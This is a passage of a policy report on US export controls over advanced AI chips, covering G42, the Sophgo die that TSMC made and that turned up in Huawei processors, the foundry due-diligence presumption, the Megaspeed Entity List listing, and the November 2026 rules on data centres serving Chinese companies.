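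Engagement changed G42 much more than it changed the UAE. Emirati officials told CSIS that they accepted "decoupling" from China in AI, but one strategist called a complete break "anathema". e& works with Huawei and also has cloud agreements with Microsoft and Amazon. At the time of CSIS's research, it owned 40 percent of Khazna, which was building Microsoft's data centres. In July 2024 the Emirati air force trained with China's in Xinjiang. A country can reasonably trade with both China and the United States, but a Huawei engineer who has lost access to G42 may still work for a company that shares G42's buildings, networks or shareholders.

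Opponents say that nobody can verify such a break, and that Chinese companies will use the Gulf as a back door to American chips. Some ties are easier to check than others. Anyone with access to a data centre can see whether its servers are Huawei's. Outsiders can find out who bought a shareholding, as Bloomberg did with Lunate, though it took months. It is much harder to see who logs in to a cluster, or what former partners still tell each other. CSIS also found it odd that China, which had retaliated against other countries for similar steps, did not publicly complain about the discarded hardware, and wondered whether the two governments had a quiet understanding. This is speculation, and China may simply have wanted to stay on good terms with a major trading partner.

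There is no public example of G42 serving as a back door, though it remains possible. Most of the experience so far comes from a period when chips arrived in small numbers and under strict licences, so it is weak evidence of how G42 will behave when it can buy as many as it likes. It does suggest that the licences were tolerable. G42 complained about their cost but accepted them because the Emiratis saw American technology as the best, as their officials repeatedly told CSIS. By the reasoning used to support engagement, the United States therefore had no need to give up its conditions.

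The engagement argument justifies the licences of 2024 and 2025 much better than the July rule that replaced them. Just Security found no new security commitments from the UAE in return for the rule and no visible concessions on China. Defenders of the rule can reply that the licences were no longer an attractive offer, since G42 had received only its first batch eight months after the approval of 35,000 chips, and Huawei had for some time been telling Gulf officials that the United States was an unreliable supplier. But Just Security attributes much of the delay to infighting in Washington, and the government could have processed applications faster without abolishing them. It could also have put the bans on Chinese staff and Chinese model training into the approved list.

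The Saudi company Humain received the same allowance as G42 in November 2025 and had at least some of its Blackwell chips by December. It had earlier spoken publicly of 600,000 chips over three years. Saudi Arabia also has ties to Chinese companies, including joint ventures with Alibaba and with SenseTime, an AI company on the Entity List, and a $400 million investment in the model developer Zhipu. But BIS did not move Saudi Arabia to Country Group A:5 or name Humain as an approved recipient. Humain must therefore still apply for every further shipment, and officials can make each approval depend on who works in its data centres and who rents its chips.

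## Sophgo and TSMC: chips made for an unlisted customer that reached Huawei

Unlike the public record on G42, the record on Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, includes a diverted chip. In 2024 a research firm took apart one of Huawei's AI processors and found a die (the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits) that TSMC had made in Taiwan. Since 2020 TSMC had needed an American licence to make such a die for Huawei. TSMC had accepted an order for a matching die from Sophgo, which was not on the Entity List at the time. BIS then added Sophgo to the list and changed how foundries must classify the chips they make for other companies.

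### From the order to the listing

Sophgo is an affiliate of Bitmain, which makes bitcoin-mining machines, according to Silicon UK's *US ‘Adding Sophgo’ To Blacklist Over Link To Huawei AI Chip*. Sophgo ordered dies from TSMC in its own name. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't set to ban Huawei intermediary Sophgo over AI chip supplies* reports that Huawei had designed them as computing chiplets (dies meant to share a package with other dies) for its Ascend 910 processor, which would mean that only Huawei could use them.

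TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to see how they were made, found a TSMC-made die inside Huawei's Ascend 910B. The die matched a chip Sophgo had ordered from TSMC, according to Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?*, which cites Reuters. In October 2024 TSMC said it had stopped supplying Sophgo. It also promptly notified the US authorities, according to AleksandarK's *TSMC Cuts Off Chinese Firm For Reportedly Shipping to Sanctioned Huawei*, which draws on the same Reuters story. The US government then imposed restrictions on TSMC itself, according to the South China Morning Post's *US blacklists company that ordered TSMC chip found in Huawei processor* (2025).

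The evidence that TSMC made the die is stronger than the evidence that Sophgo ordered it. Anyone with another 910B and the right equipment can repeat the teardown, but confirming the link to Sophgo requires comparing the die with TSMC's order records, which outsiders can't see. TSMC's decision to cut off Sophgo as a customer does suggest that it found the match convincing.

The End-User Review Committee listed Sophgo with effect from 16 January 2025. BIS's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) names 16 entities, 14 in China and two in Singapore. BIS accused them of helping to develop advanced chips that further China's weapons and surveillance programmes and of supplying Chinese public security agencies. It also said that they "pose a risk of diversion to Huawei". The notice did not mention the TSMC die or allege that Sophgo had already diverted anything. Press accounts went further. Tom's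 Hardware wrote that Sophgo had violated US export rules, and South China Morning Post called the die's use in Huawei's processor illegal. The committee needs only a significant risk to list a company, so the milder official wording does not mean that BIS doubted the story. In its press release, but not in the listing notice, BIS described companies like Sophgo as "acting at the behest of Beijing".

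All 16 entries carry footnote 4, so TSMC now needs a licence to make chips for Sophgo and should expect a refusal.

### Dies in a later Huawei chip

TSMC's dies were still turning up in Huawei's products a year after Sophgo was cut off. Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported in October 2025 that TechInsights had opened multiple samples of the newer Ascend 910C and concluded that TSMC had made their dies. The firm also found components from Samsung and SK Hynix, the two large South Korean memory makers. The most likely explanation is that Huawei had stockpiled dies, but the samples may also have been assembled well before the teardown. A teardown can't show which customer ordered a die, so some of these dies may have reached Huawei through a customer other than Sophgo.

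These findings support BIS's May 2025 guidance on Ascend chips, which presumes a violation without evidence about any particular chip. There is now physical evidence that at least some 910B and 910C units contain dies that TSMC would have needed a licence to make for Huawei. A buyer of those models would find it harder to argue that a violation is theoretical.

Taking apart a few samples can't show how many dies Huawei obtained. Nor does a number of dies translate directly into a number of processors, because some dies fail during packaging and one processor may contain more than one of them:

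processors = dies × share that survive packaging and testing ÷ computing dies per processor

If 90 percent of the dies survive, every 100,000 would yield 90,000 processors with one computing die each, or 45,000 with two. A processor with two dies can do up to twice as much work, so Huawei's total gain in computing power depends more on the number of good dies than on how it packages them.

### Why the order looked lawful

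In 2024, a Chinese company that was not on the Entity List could order an advanced die from TSMC without a licence if the die stayed below the performance thresholds for controlled accelerators. A check of Sophgo's corporate ties would have turned up Bitmain, not Huawei. The 50 percent rule did not yet exist, and it would have applied only if listed companies had owned at least half of Sophgo. TSMC would mainly have needed to know what the die could do, and foundries relied heavily on their customers for that information.

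In October 2023, BIS introduced Red Flag 19 to help foundries check orders. The flag applied to any chip that combined more than 50 billion transistors with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that feeds data to AI processors. A foundry that received an order for such a chip was supposed to investigate, whatever the customer said about the chip's performance.

BIS explained in its January 2025 foundry due diligence rule why this had not been enough. Red Flag 19 gave foundries no guidance about chips that exceed the performance thresholds with fewer than 50 billion transistors. A customer could also order a die just under the limit and have another company package it into something more powerful. The second gap matters most for an order like Sophgo's. The packager adds HBM separately, so a foundry that ships a bare die may never see the finished product that would have triggered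 the red flag.

A foundry may be unable to tell from a customer's design file how fast the chip will be. Its contract may forbid it to analyse the confidential file, and BIS conceded that speed can be hard to judge even with the file.

These admissions bear on whether TSMC broke the law. The foreign direct product rule for Huawei requires knowledge of Huawei's involvement, so a case against TSMC under that rule would depend on what its staff noticed about Sophgo and whether they ignored it. Separately, if the die exceeded the thresholds in the chip controls, TSMC needed a licence to send it to any customer in China, even one with no connection to Huawei. TSMC could respond that BIS had found its own red flags inadequate for identifying which chips exceeded the thresholds.

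BIS has also shown some confidence in TSMC. In the January 2025 rule, three months after TSMC cut off Sophgo, BIS named TSMC as one of 24 packaging companies whose statements of a chip's transistor count it would accept. BIS and other agencies had vetted each company. This suggests that officials believed a customer had deceived TSMC, although being on the list does not protect TSMC from a penalty for earlier shipments.

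### The presumption of January 2025

The foundry rule took effect on the same day as Sophgo's listing, and foundries had to comply from 31 January. It covers logic chips made at the "16/14 nanometer node" or below, or with non-planar transistors. Before the rule, a foundry could treat an advanced die as uncontrolled unless something suggested otherwise. Now, when a foundry or packaging company exports a chip covered by the rule, it must presume that the chip falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centres. It can overcome this presumption in one of three ways.

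**The designer has official status.** BIS initially approved 33 designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Taiwan's MediaTek. Others can apply unless their head office or ultimate parent is in Country Group D:5 or Macau. BIS reasoned that such companies could be pressured to give foundries false information. A designer based in Taiwan or certain allied countries could also count as "authorised" without approval if it had no Chinese parent and let the foundry report on its orders. Under the rule as issued, these conditions were enough only until 13 April 2026. Since then, a designer has also had to apply for approval, and its authorised status lapses 180 days after it applies.

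**The foundry packages the chip itself.** It must do so outside D:5 countries and Macau, and attest that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For products without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

**An approved company packages the chip.** The packager then makes the same attestation, with the same limits.

BIS chose transistor counts because a foundry can work them out without trusting the customer:

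approximated transistor count = transistor density of the manufacturing process × area of the die

The density is the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre, not the number the designer used, so a customer cannot lower the count by claiming that half the die is empty. If a process fits 90 million transistors into a square millimetre, a die of 300 square millimetres counts as 27 billion, which is below the limit. Two of these dies in one package count as 54 billion, which is far above it. Because the limit applies to the finished package, BIS accepts the figure only from a packager it trusts.

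An order like Sophgo's would now fail this test if TSMC shipped bare dies to an unapproved packager. Nobody qualified to do so could attest to the finished product, so TSMC would have to treat the dies as controlled accelerators and apply for a licence to send them to China.

The presumption determines only how a foundry classifies a chip. Whether the chip needs a licence still depends on its destination and recipient. BIS wrote the rule to work alongside the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement, but then declined to enforce that requirement. As a result, the presumption has probably mattered less for designers in places like Germany than its drafters expected.

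Foundries must send BIS quarterly reports on authorised designers, naming the designer, the products and the quantities sold. They must also complete a vetting form that covers, among other things, whether a freight forwarder is listed as the final destination and whether anyone seems to be paying too much. A designer that seeks full approval faces a broader review, in which the committee considers its "relationships with U.S. and foreign companies". Business ties to Huawei could therefore count against a designer even if they were lawful and involved no shared ownership.

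It is less clear how firmly the government has enforced all this. In August 2026 a House member called for enforcing a Biden-era export control so that "chipmakers conduct adequate due diligence on their customers", according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*. That description fits the foundry rule.

### How the November 2026 rule narrowed the exits

In November 2026 BIS closed the two routes that depend on transistor counts to a large group of designers, leaving them only the route based on official status. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), an article in a Korean electronics daily, reports that a foundry can no longer use a transistor count, its own or an approved packager's, if the designer is located or ultimately headquartered in Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Morrison Foerster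 confirms that the change depends on the location of the designer or of its ultimate parent's head office.

The table shows how a foundry can overcome the presumption for designers that BIS has not approved.

| Designer | January 2025 rule | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| German-owned, in Germany | Authorised status or transistor count | The same, though authorised status is now temporary |
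| Malaysian-owned, in Malaysia | Transistor count | No way unless BIS approves the designer |
| Chinese-owned, in Malaysia | Transistor count | No way, and BIS cannot approve the designer |
| Chinese-owned, in China | Transistor count | No way, and BIS cannot approve the designer |

A foundry with no way to overcome the presumption can still apply for a licence.

TSMC immediately told staff to halt affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer obtains a US licence, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), which carries a Reuters report based on two people familiar with the matter. Chinese designers can generally still order chips made with the older 28- and 40-nanometre processes if the chips don't use HBM or advanced packaging. Samsung also suspended some shipments to Chinese customers, according to a Financial Times report cited in the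 same article. TSMC said it would comply with the new regulations "as applicable" and declined to comment on market rumours.

The November change goes well beyond what was needed to stop another order like Sophgo's. The January rule already covered bare dies that are hard to trace once another company packages them. The new restrictions apply to chips that a trusted company has packaged and whose transistors it has counted. In January 2025, BIS had thought it "very unlikely" that a chip below the transistor limit was an advanced AI chip. BIS justified the change as giving the government "critical oversight" of companies from certain countries that use advanced factories elsewhere. A more concrete description of the target is Chinese investors who set up front companies in Southeast Asia and split their designs so that each chip stays under the limit. A buyer could then connect many smaller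 chips in a server to make up for the limited power of each one.

There is some evidence that the limit was letting AI chips through. A separate source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre process until 19 November. Reuters could not verify how TSMC came to make those chips, so they may not all have relied on a transistor count. But most leading AI chips use a 7-nanometre process or a smaller one, so continued access would give BIS good reason to reconsider its earlier confidence.

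The rule also hurts companies that don't make AI accelerators. Many ordinary chips use processes of 16 nanometres or below, and Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, reports that the rule threatens chips for smartphones, televisions and cars. A Chinese designer of television chips could previously clear its product by having an approved company count the transistors, but now needs a licence for the same chip. The change also hurts companies in allied countries. Six of the 24 approved packagers are Korean, and 이 notes that the exemption they provided was used mainly by smaller designers without official status.

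A designer trying to avoid the rule now has to hide who owns it rather than how many transistors its chip has. It could place its order through a Taiwanese or Japanese company that appears to have no Chinese parent. TSMC seems to expect this. According to The Straits Times, its new guidance requires closer checks on customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packaging providers and shipping routes, including for orders placed through intermediaries in Taiwan, Japan, Europe and the United States. Those checks would catch a subsidiary more easily than an independent company quietly ordering dies for somebody else, which is what Sophgo appears to have been.

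### Why a die is not like a smuggled GPU

The Sophgo case is physical evidence that restricted hardware reached a blacklisted company, apparently through a partner that was not blacklisted. By contrast, the allegations against G42 concern software and rest on anonymous intelligence sources, and accounts differ on whether Aivres's servers ever entered China. The Sophgo case is also evidence against using visible business ties as the main test of risk. G42's Huawei equipment was well known and led to years of scrutiny, while Sophgo's affiliation on record was with a maker of bitcoin-mining machines.

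The Sophgo case is weaker evidence about companies that buy finished Nvidia processors, or GPUs. Nvidia designs its own GPUs and knows how powerful each one is, but where they go after the sale is uncertain. TSMC knew where it was sending Sophgo's dies but could not be sure what they were or whose product they would end up in. Better shipment tracking would help with GPUs, but it would not have revealed that TSMC was making part of an Ascend processor.

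The buyers' motives also differ. A cloud company that orders Nvidia servers has an obvious use for them and may decide to resell them only later, when a Chinese buyer offers enough. If Huawei designed the dies, Sophgo had no comparable use for them, so diversion must have been the purpose of the order from the start. A foundry therefore has its best chance of preventing diversion before it starts production. It also has far more power to do so than most GPU sellers, because only a few factories in the world can make such dies, while a finished server can pass through many distributors.

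Huawei helped expose the dies by selling Ascend processors, since a research firm could open one and examine the silicon. A company that smuggles Nvidia servers into a private data centre doesn't have to show them to anyone, and their chips would look the same as those of Nvidia's lawful customers. To prove that kind of diversion, investigators have to find the servers or show that they are missing from where they should be.

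## Megaspeed: a Singapore cloud company suspected of sending chips to China

American officials have been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed International, a data-centre company in Singapore, passed restricted Nvidia chips to buyers in China. On 23 November 2026, BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, citing a "significant risk" of diversion. BIS did not find that any diversion had occurred. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and no criminal charge against it had become public by early December 2026.

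### A gaming company's spin-off with unclear owners

Megaspeed began as a spin-off of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company, and rose to prominence during the AI boom, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). It sells cloud computing by filling data centres with servers and renting out their computing power. Stanciuc (2026), in *US blacklists Megaspeed*, says it has long been one of Nvidia's bigger customers. It wholly owns a Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix.

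Megaspeed's current owner is unclear, and American investigators have been examining the company's ownership for more than a year. Raw Story's *'Zero effect!' Expert spots critical flaw in Trump admin's toothless chips crackdown* (2026) reports that Alice Huang, chief executive in 2025, had acquired the company, but does not give the date or the size of her stake.

Megaspeed's ownership matters because of the headquarters rule. If a Chinese company was its ultimate parent, its suppliers should have had a licence for the controlled accelerators they sent it, even if the chips never left Malaysia. If its owners really were in Singapore, suppliers could generally send it chips in Singapore or Malaysia without a licence until 19 November 2026, when BIS began to require one for those countries. The rule would be hard to apply to an individual owner, because it depends on where a parent has its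 head office and a person doesn't have one.

"Smuggling" could therefore describe several kinds of conduct, and not all of them were illegal at the time.

| What Megaspeed might have done before November 2026 | Would it have broken US rules? |
|---|---|
| Bought accelerators while a Chinese company was its ultimate parent | Yes, if the supplier had no licence |
| Shipped accelerators to China | Yes, without a licence, whoever owned Megaspeed |
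| Sold accelerators in Malaysia to a Chinese company's subsidiary | Yes, without a licence, under the headquarters rule |
| Rented computing power to customers in China | Generally no, unless it knew of a weapons or military-intelligence purpose |

The last possibility would be the hardest to prosecute, because usually no rule forbade a Chinese customer from training its models on Megaspeed's servers. The customer could have trained them there almost as well as on its own servers.

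### The inquiry from 2024 to 2026

The Commerce and Justice Departments gave the fullest official account in a joint statement on 17 November 2026 (Department of Justice, 2026). Commerce opened its inquiry in 2024 after its monitoring for semiconductor diversion found suspicious activity, which the departments did not describe.

In May 2025, Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for records of its "direct or indirect" sales to Megaspeed. They needed records of indirect sales because many of Nvidia's chips reach customers through server makers, so Nvidia's invoices may not show how many chips a buyer received.

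Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. That month, BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officials carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed, a visit to confirm that exported goods are where they should be, and interviewed Alice Huang. The departments did not say whether the agents found all the chips or whether Nvidia acted before or after the visit. Stanciuc reports that Nvidia says it chose to stop selling to Megaspeed. That may well be true, but Nvidia made that choice within weeks of being asked for its records, so the investigation probably prompted it.

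A no-sell list is a company's private decision about whom to supply, so Nvidia's decision did not bind AMD or a dealer in second-hand servers. An Entity List entry would have bound them too, but BIS did not create one for another 17 months. There is no public evidence that another supplier sold to Megaspeed in the meantime, but for most of that period one could have done so lawfully if Megaspeed was not Chinese-owned and the supplier had no reason to expect diversion.

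After the end-use check, the Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation. Commerce paused its own inquiry at Justice's request, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). Megaspeed says Alice Huang left the company in August 2025. Bloomberg reported that she is now in China with the Chinese government's knowledge, which will make it hard for American prosecutors to question her again.

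In their joint statement, the two departments promised to pursue Megaspeed "for any criminal conduct that may have occurred", which leaves open whether there was any. They also said that under the Trump administration prosecutors have charged seventeen defendants, in six investigations, over the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors. Since prosecutors are willing to bring such cases, the absence of charges against Megaspeed suggests they did not yet have a case they were ready to make public. It is weak evidence that the company did nothing wrong, because export investigations can take years and courts can keep charges sealed.

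Megaspeed says it complies with all applicable American and local laws on shipments of advanced technology. According to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), the company has hired outside lawyers to investigate press reports about its business and says the reports' claims lack verifiable evidence. The lawyers should at least be able to identify the shareholders, but Megaspeed will decide what to publish.

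Singapore has not cleared the company either. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on 24 November that investigations were continuing and that his government was still talking to American authorities. He did not want companies to use Singapore "as a conduit" to get around American export controls.

### The seven companies BIS listed

BIS filed the listing, Federal Register document 2026-23999, on 23 November. It took effect that day, two days before its formal publication. BIS gave a single reason for listing all seven companies, a "significant risk" of their "being or becoming involved" in diverting advanced computing goods to unauthorised uses or users.

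"Being or becoming" covers a company that is diverting chips now and one that has never done so but might. Either is enough for the End-User Review Committee to list a company, though the committee may have stronger evidence that it did not publish. The rule does not identify any diverted chip or its recipient. It also does not specify who owns the seven companies or which of them took part in which transaction, as 日本時事新聞's *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに 東南アジア経由の先端半導体の転用を警戒* (2026) points out. Some headlines went further than the rule by saying BIS had listed the companies "over China chip diversion".

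The names, aliases and addresses in the listing do reveal some connections, and press reports supply a few more.

| Company | Listed under | Connection |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed International Pte. Ltd. | Singapore | The main company; also listed as 7Road International |
| Swiftdata Pte. Ltd. | Singapore | Press reports call it a Megaspeed affiliate |
| Apex Enterprise Solutions (Singapore) Private Limited | Singapore | Press reports call it an Alibaba subsidiary |
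| Speedmatrix Sdn Bhd. | Malaysia | Wholly owned by Megaspeed |
| PT Megaspeed International | Malaysia | Same three addresses as Speedmatrix |
| MSFusion Sdn. Bhd. | Malaysia | One office next to a unit that Speedmatrix uses |
| Megaspeed (Thailand) Co., Ltd. | Thailand | Also listed as 7Road International |

The neighbouring offices are units B0341 and B0342 of Eko Galleria, a commercial complex in the Malaysian state of Johor. Their proximity suggests that the same people run the companies. It is not evidence of diversion, since related companies often share premises and a unit in a commercial complex is unlikely to hold thousands of AI servers. BIS has not published the locations of the data centres it was worried about.

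Stanciuc counts Apex among Megaspeed's affiliates, but *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) and Telecompaper's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary in chip crackdown* identify it as a subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. BIS has not explained what connects Apex to Megaspeed. Alibaba says Apex has never diverted advanced chips covered by US export restrictions, and has promised to pursue all legal avenues to protect its rights and reputation. If Apex does belong to Alibaba, it already needed a licence for controlled accelerators under the headquarters rule, so the listing mainly adds a licence requirement for ordinary US-regulated goods. The listing does not extend to Alibaba itself.

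BIS had to name Speedmatrix separately, even though Megaspeed owns all of it, because a listing does not cover subsidiaries while the Affiliates Rule is suspended. The rule is due to return on 10 January 2027. Until then, Megaspeed could register another subsidiary that the listing would not cover.

### The dispute over the missing footnote

All seven entries require a licence "for all items subject to the EAR", with a presumption of denial. None has a footnote like the ones BIS gave Huawei and Sophgo, which extend US control to foreign-made goods. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, noticed the omission within hours. He argued that because TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, "this rule does not ban the shipment of Nvidia chips to Megaspeed" and therefore has "ZERO effect". He thought either BIS had made a drafting error or somebody had weakened the listing on purpose.

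BIS rejected this. "It is now unlawful to export any advanced SI chips to Megaspeed," its spokesman Thomas Wackman said, including chips made outside the United States. A Commerce official added that the listing did not need its own provision on foreign-made goods because existing regulations put AI chips shipped abroad under BIS's jurisdiction.

The text supports BIS on the main point. An entry without a footnote covers only goods that are already "subject to the EAR", so the dispute is over whether that includes a Taiwanese-made accelerator on its way to Malaysia. Four days before the listing, BIS began requiring a licence for advanced chips going to Malaysia and four other countries. BIS can require a licence only for goods that are subject to the EAR, so if Taiwanese-made chips were not, this country rule would cover almost none of the chips it was written for. According to Raw Story,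 McGuire accepted that the country rule "already" requires a licence for chips going to Malaysia. If it does, those chips are subject to the EAR, and Megaspeed's entry covers them too.

The entry also means that officials start from a presumption of denial when they review an application to ship to Megaspeed. Under the country rule alone, they would consider it case by case. This change matters, but less than it would have in 2025, when suppliers could generally ship to Malaysia without applying.

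McGuire's criticism is stronger for other goods and other places. The table compares the listing with one that carried footnote 4, as Sophgo's does.

| Shipment to Megaspeed | Listing as written | Listing with footnote 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia accelerator made in Taiwan, delivered in Malaysia | Licence, presumption of denial | The same |
| Any server shipped from the United States | Licence, presumption of denial | The same |
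| Weaker chip made in Taiwan, below the AI chip thresholds | Usually no licence | Usually a licence |
| Accelerator made in Taiwan, delivered in Japan | Licence, on BIS's account; less certain | Licence |

Shilov (2026), in *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, pointed out the gap for weaker chips. Wackman's answer does not resolve this, since he spoke only of "advanced" ones. A foreign-made processor below the thresholds is often outside the EAR, in which case an entry covering "all items subject to the EAR" does not cover it. Connecting many such chips could make up for their weakness, though it would require more electricity and networking.

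The Japanese example is less certain because earlier versions of the control on foreign-made accelerators applied only to particular destinations and recipients. The Commerce official's statement implies that the control now applies everywhere. If it does not, Megaspeed could take delivery of Taiwanese-made chips in a country that the licence requirement doesn't cover. A footnote would have removed this doubt because it applies to the company in every country. It would also have stayed in force if BIS later dropped Malaysia or Singapore from the country rule.

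BIS has not explained why it left out a provision that it had included in all 16 entries when it listed Sophgo, though adding it would have been easy. The omission leaves a gap in marginal cases, but suppliers who read McGuire's first posts as permission to ship Nvidia accelerators to Megaspeed in Malaysia would be taking a serious legal risk.

### The chips Megaspeed already has

A listing restricts what a company can receive, so Megaspeed can keep using the servers it owns. This will become harder over time, because listed companies struggle to get spare parts and updates for equipment they already run. Shipments already on their way on 23 November can still proceed on the old terms if they reach Megaspeed by 23 December. This grace period mainly helps with ordinary goods, since accelerators for these countries had needed a licence since 19 November.

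The listing also does little to stop Megaspeed from selling its servers, because a seller does not count as a party to the transaction. The country rule partly fills this gap. Morrison Foerster describes it as requiring a licence for advanced chips sent "to or within" the five countries, so a Malaysian company that bought Megaspeed's accelerators would generally need one. Sending them to China would require a licence in any case.

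Malaysia has gone further than BIS. On 24 November its trade ministry said the country's investment agency would advise every data-centre operator not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them services, according to *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms* (Faisal, 2026). The EAR doesn't cover floor space in Johor, so a landlord there doesn't normally need an American licence to rent to Megaspeed. If the operators follow the advice, Megaspeed may have to switch off or move servers that the American listing lets it keep using. Moving them would create an opportunity to divert them, so it would help if Malaysian officials recorded where the servers went.

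The ministry counted only two of the seven companies, Speedmatrix and MSFusion, as Malaysian. BIS also listed PT Megaspeed International under Malaysia, but "PT" is the usual abbreviation for an Indonesian limited company. An exporter who screens customers by country could easily miss an Indonesian company that BIS listed under Malaysian addresses.

### Why BIS took so long

By November 2026, the administration was quarreling publicly over the delay. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, blamed Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. "Many other departments were pushing for this, and Commerce had the pen," Bessent told CNBC. Stanciuc says there were four such departments. Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator who had campaigned for the listing, named State, Treasury and War (the Defense Department) as three of them. Axios reported that Bessent had confronted Lutnick about Megaspeed at a White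 House meeting. Commerce denies that this happened.

A listing needs only a majority of the End-User Review Committee's four or five members, so if the critics are right about the other departments' support, Megaspeed should have been on the list months earlier. Either the committee never voted, or it voted and Commerce, which chairs it, did not publish the result. None of the officials involved has said which, and Bessent's remark about the pen would fit both.

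One possible explanation is the criminal investigation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026) relays a New York Times report that the Justice Department had asked Commerce to hand over the case. Prosecutors often want other agencies to hold back, because public action can alert suspects or reveal evidence. But agents had already visited Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive in June 2025, and the company must have noticed that Nvidia had stopped selling to it. BIS could also have published a listing that revealed nothing about the evidence, as it eventually did. Justice's request may explain why Commerce stopped investigating, but it is a poor reason for not listing the company.

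President Trump gave another explanation before leaving for a series of summits in Asia in November. He defended Lutnick, his commerce secretary, and said he had simply been careful not to upset China. BIS's record for the rest of the year supports this. 日本時事新聞 checked the titles of the 14 rules that BIS had published in 2026 and found only two others about the Entity List. Both dated from August and shortened the list, removing a Turkish company and two addresses of a company in Hong Kong. Megaspeed and the other six were the year's first additions, whereas a single rule in September 2025 had added 32. A wish to protect the trade truce with China can explain a pause that affected every other candidate too, which the Megaspeed investigation cannot. The administration had already suspended the Affiliates Rule as part of that truce.

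BIS had also been slow to act on the wider problem. In May 2025, the month its investigators asked Nvidia for records, it announced that it intended to require licences for advanced AI chips going to Malaysia and Thailand, and referred to known cases of diversion. The requirement took effect 18 months later. BIS said in its press release at the time that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies rarely disclaim authorship of their rules so openly, and Bessent had complained only days before about who controlled the drafting.

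The government relied on Nvidia for records of what Megaspeed had bought. Nvidia cut the company off in June 2025.

Trump then assured Nvidia's board that bringing Jensen Huang back would not threaten national security, and the board reinstated him on 23 November. BIS filed the Megaspeed listing hours later. Officials had known of the suspicious activity for about two years, so the timing suggests that publicity had more to do with the listing than any new evidence about chips. The listing may still have been justified, and the case for it may have been just as good in the summer of 2025.

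Members of both parties in Congress want to know why Commerce waited. Maria Cantwell, a Democratic senator, has challenged its handling of the case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026). The week before the listing, Ricketts proposed a bill that would have required Commerce to decide within 30 days whether to list Megaspeed and imposed restrictions in the meantime.

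## The November 2026 rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies

Until November 2026, a data-centre company such as Megaspeed could usually rent American chips to customers in China without breaking American law. Since 19 November, a BIS rule has required suppliers to get a licence before sending controlled accelerators to any foreign data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies with a head office or ultimate parent in Country Group D:5 or Macau, which in practice mostly means Chinese companies. Suppliers also need a licence to send accelerators to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are, unless the recipient is an American company. Buying equipment from Huawei does not trigger either requirement.

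### Renting chips before the rule

In a January 2009 advisory opinion, BIS concluded that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud is not subject to the EAR. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS similarly did not treat letting a foreigner run software on an American server as an export, as long as the user could not download the software and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

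Chinese companies used this freedom widely. Huxiu's *中国AI大迁徙* (2026), an essay on a Chinese technology site, describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in March 2025 with 60 hard drives in their suitcases. Their employer had rented about 300 servers there with advanced Nvidia chips. Taking any of those servers to China would have required a licence.

The main exception was a policy that BIS announced in May 2025 on training AI models for companies based in D:5 countries or Macau. It might require a licence when a supplier shipped chips to a cloud provider that would do such training, when a provider started using chips it already had for such training, or when an American supported the work. But it applied only to those who knew of a weapons or military-intelligence purpose, so it did not cover most commercial rentals.

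### How section 744.24 works

The new requirement is in section 744.24 of the EAR. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that controlled accelerators are going to a data centre that will give companies based in D:5 countries or Macau direct or indirect access to more than 12,000,000 TPP.

The licence requirement applies to the hardware, because of what the data centre will do with it, and Wiley concludes that BIS has narrowed its 2009 position without entirely overturning it. An early account, AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), wrongly describes the rule as treating remote access as an export. The affected data centres can be in any foreign country, since the test is where the customer or its ultimate parent has its head office. Another early account, Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), wrongly places them in countries under arms embargoes.

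The rule depends on the exporter's knowledge at the time of the transaction. A server maker that ships to a data centre in Finland with no reason to expect a Chinese tenant does not break the rule if one moves in a year later. But the data centre may then need a licence, because the EAR treat a change of use within a foreign country as a transfer. BIS puts this duty on the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer. According to Morrison Foerster, the duty applies even to a company that bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export.

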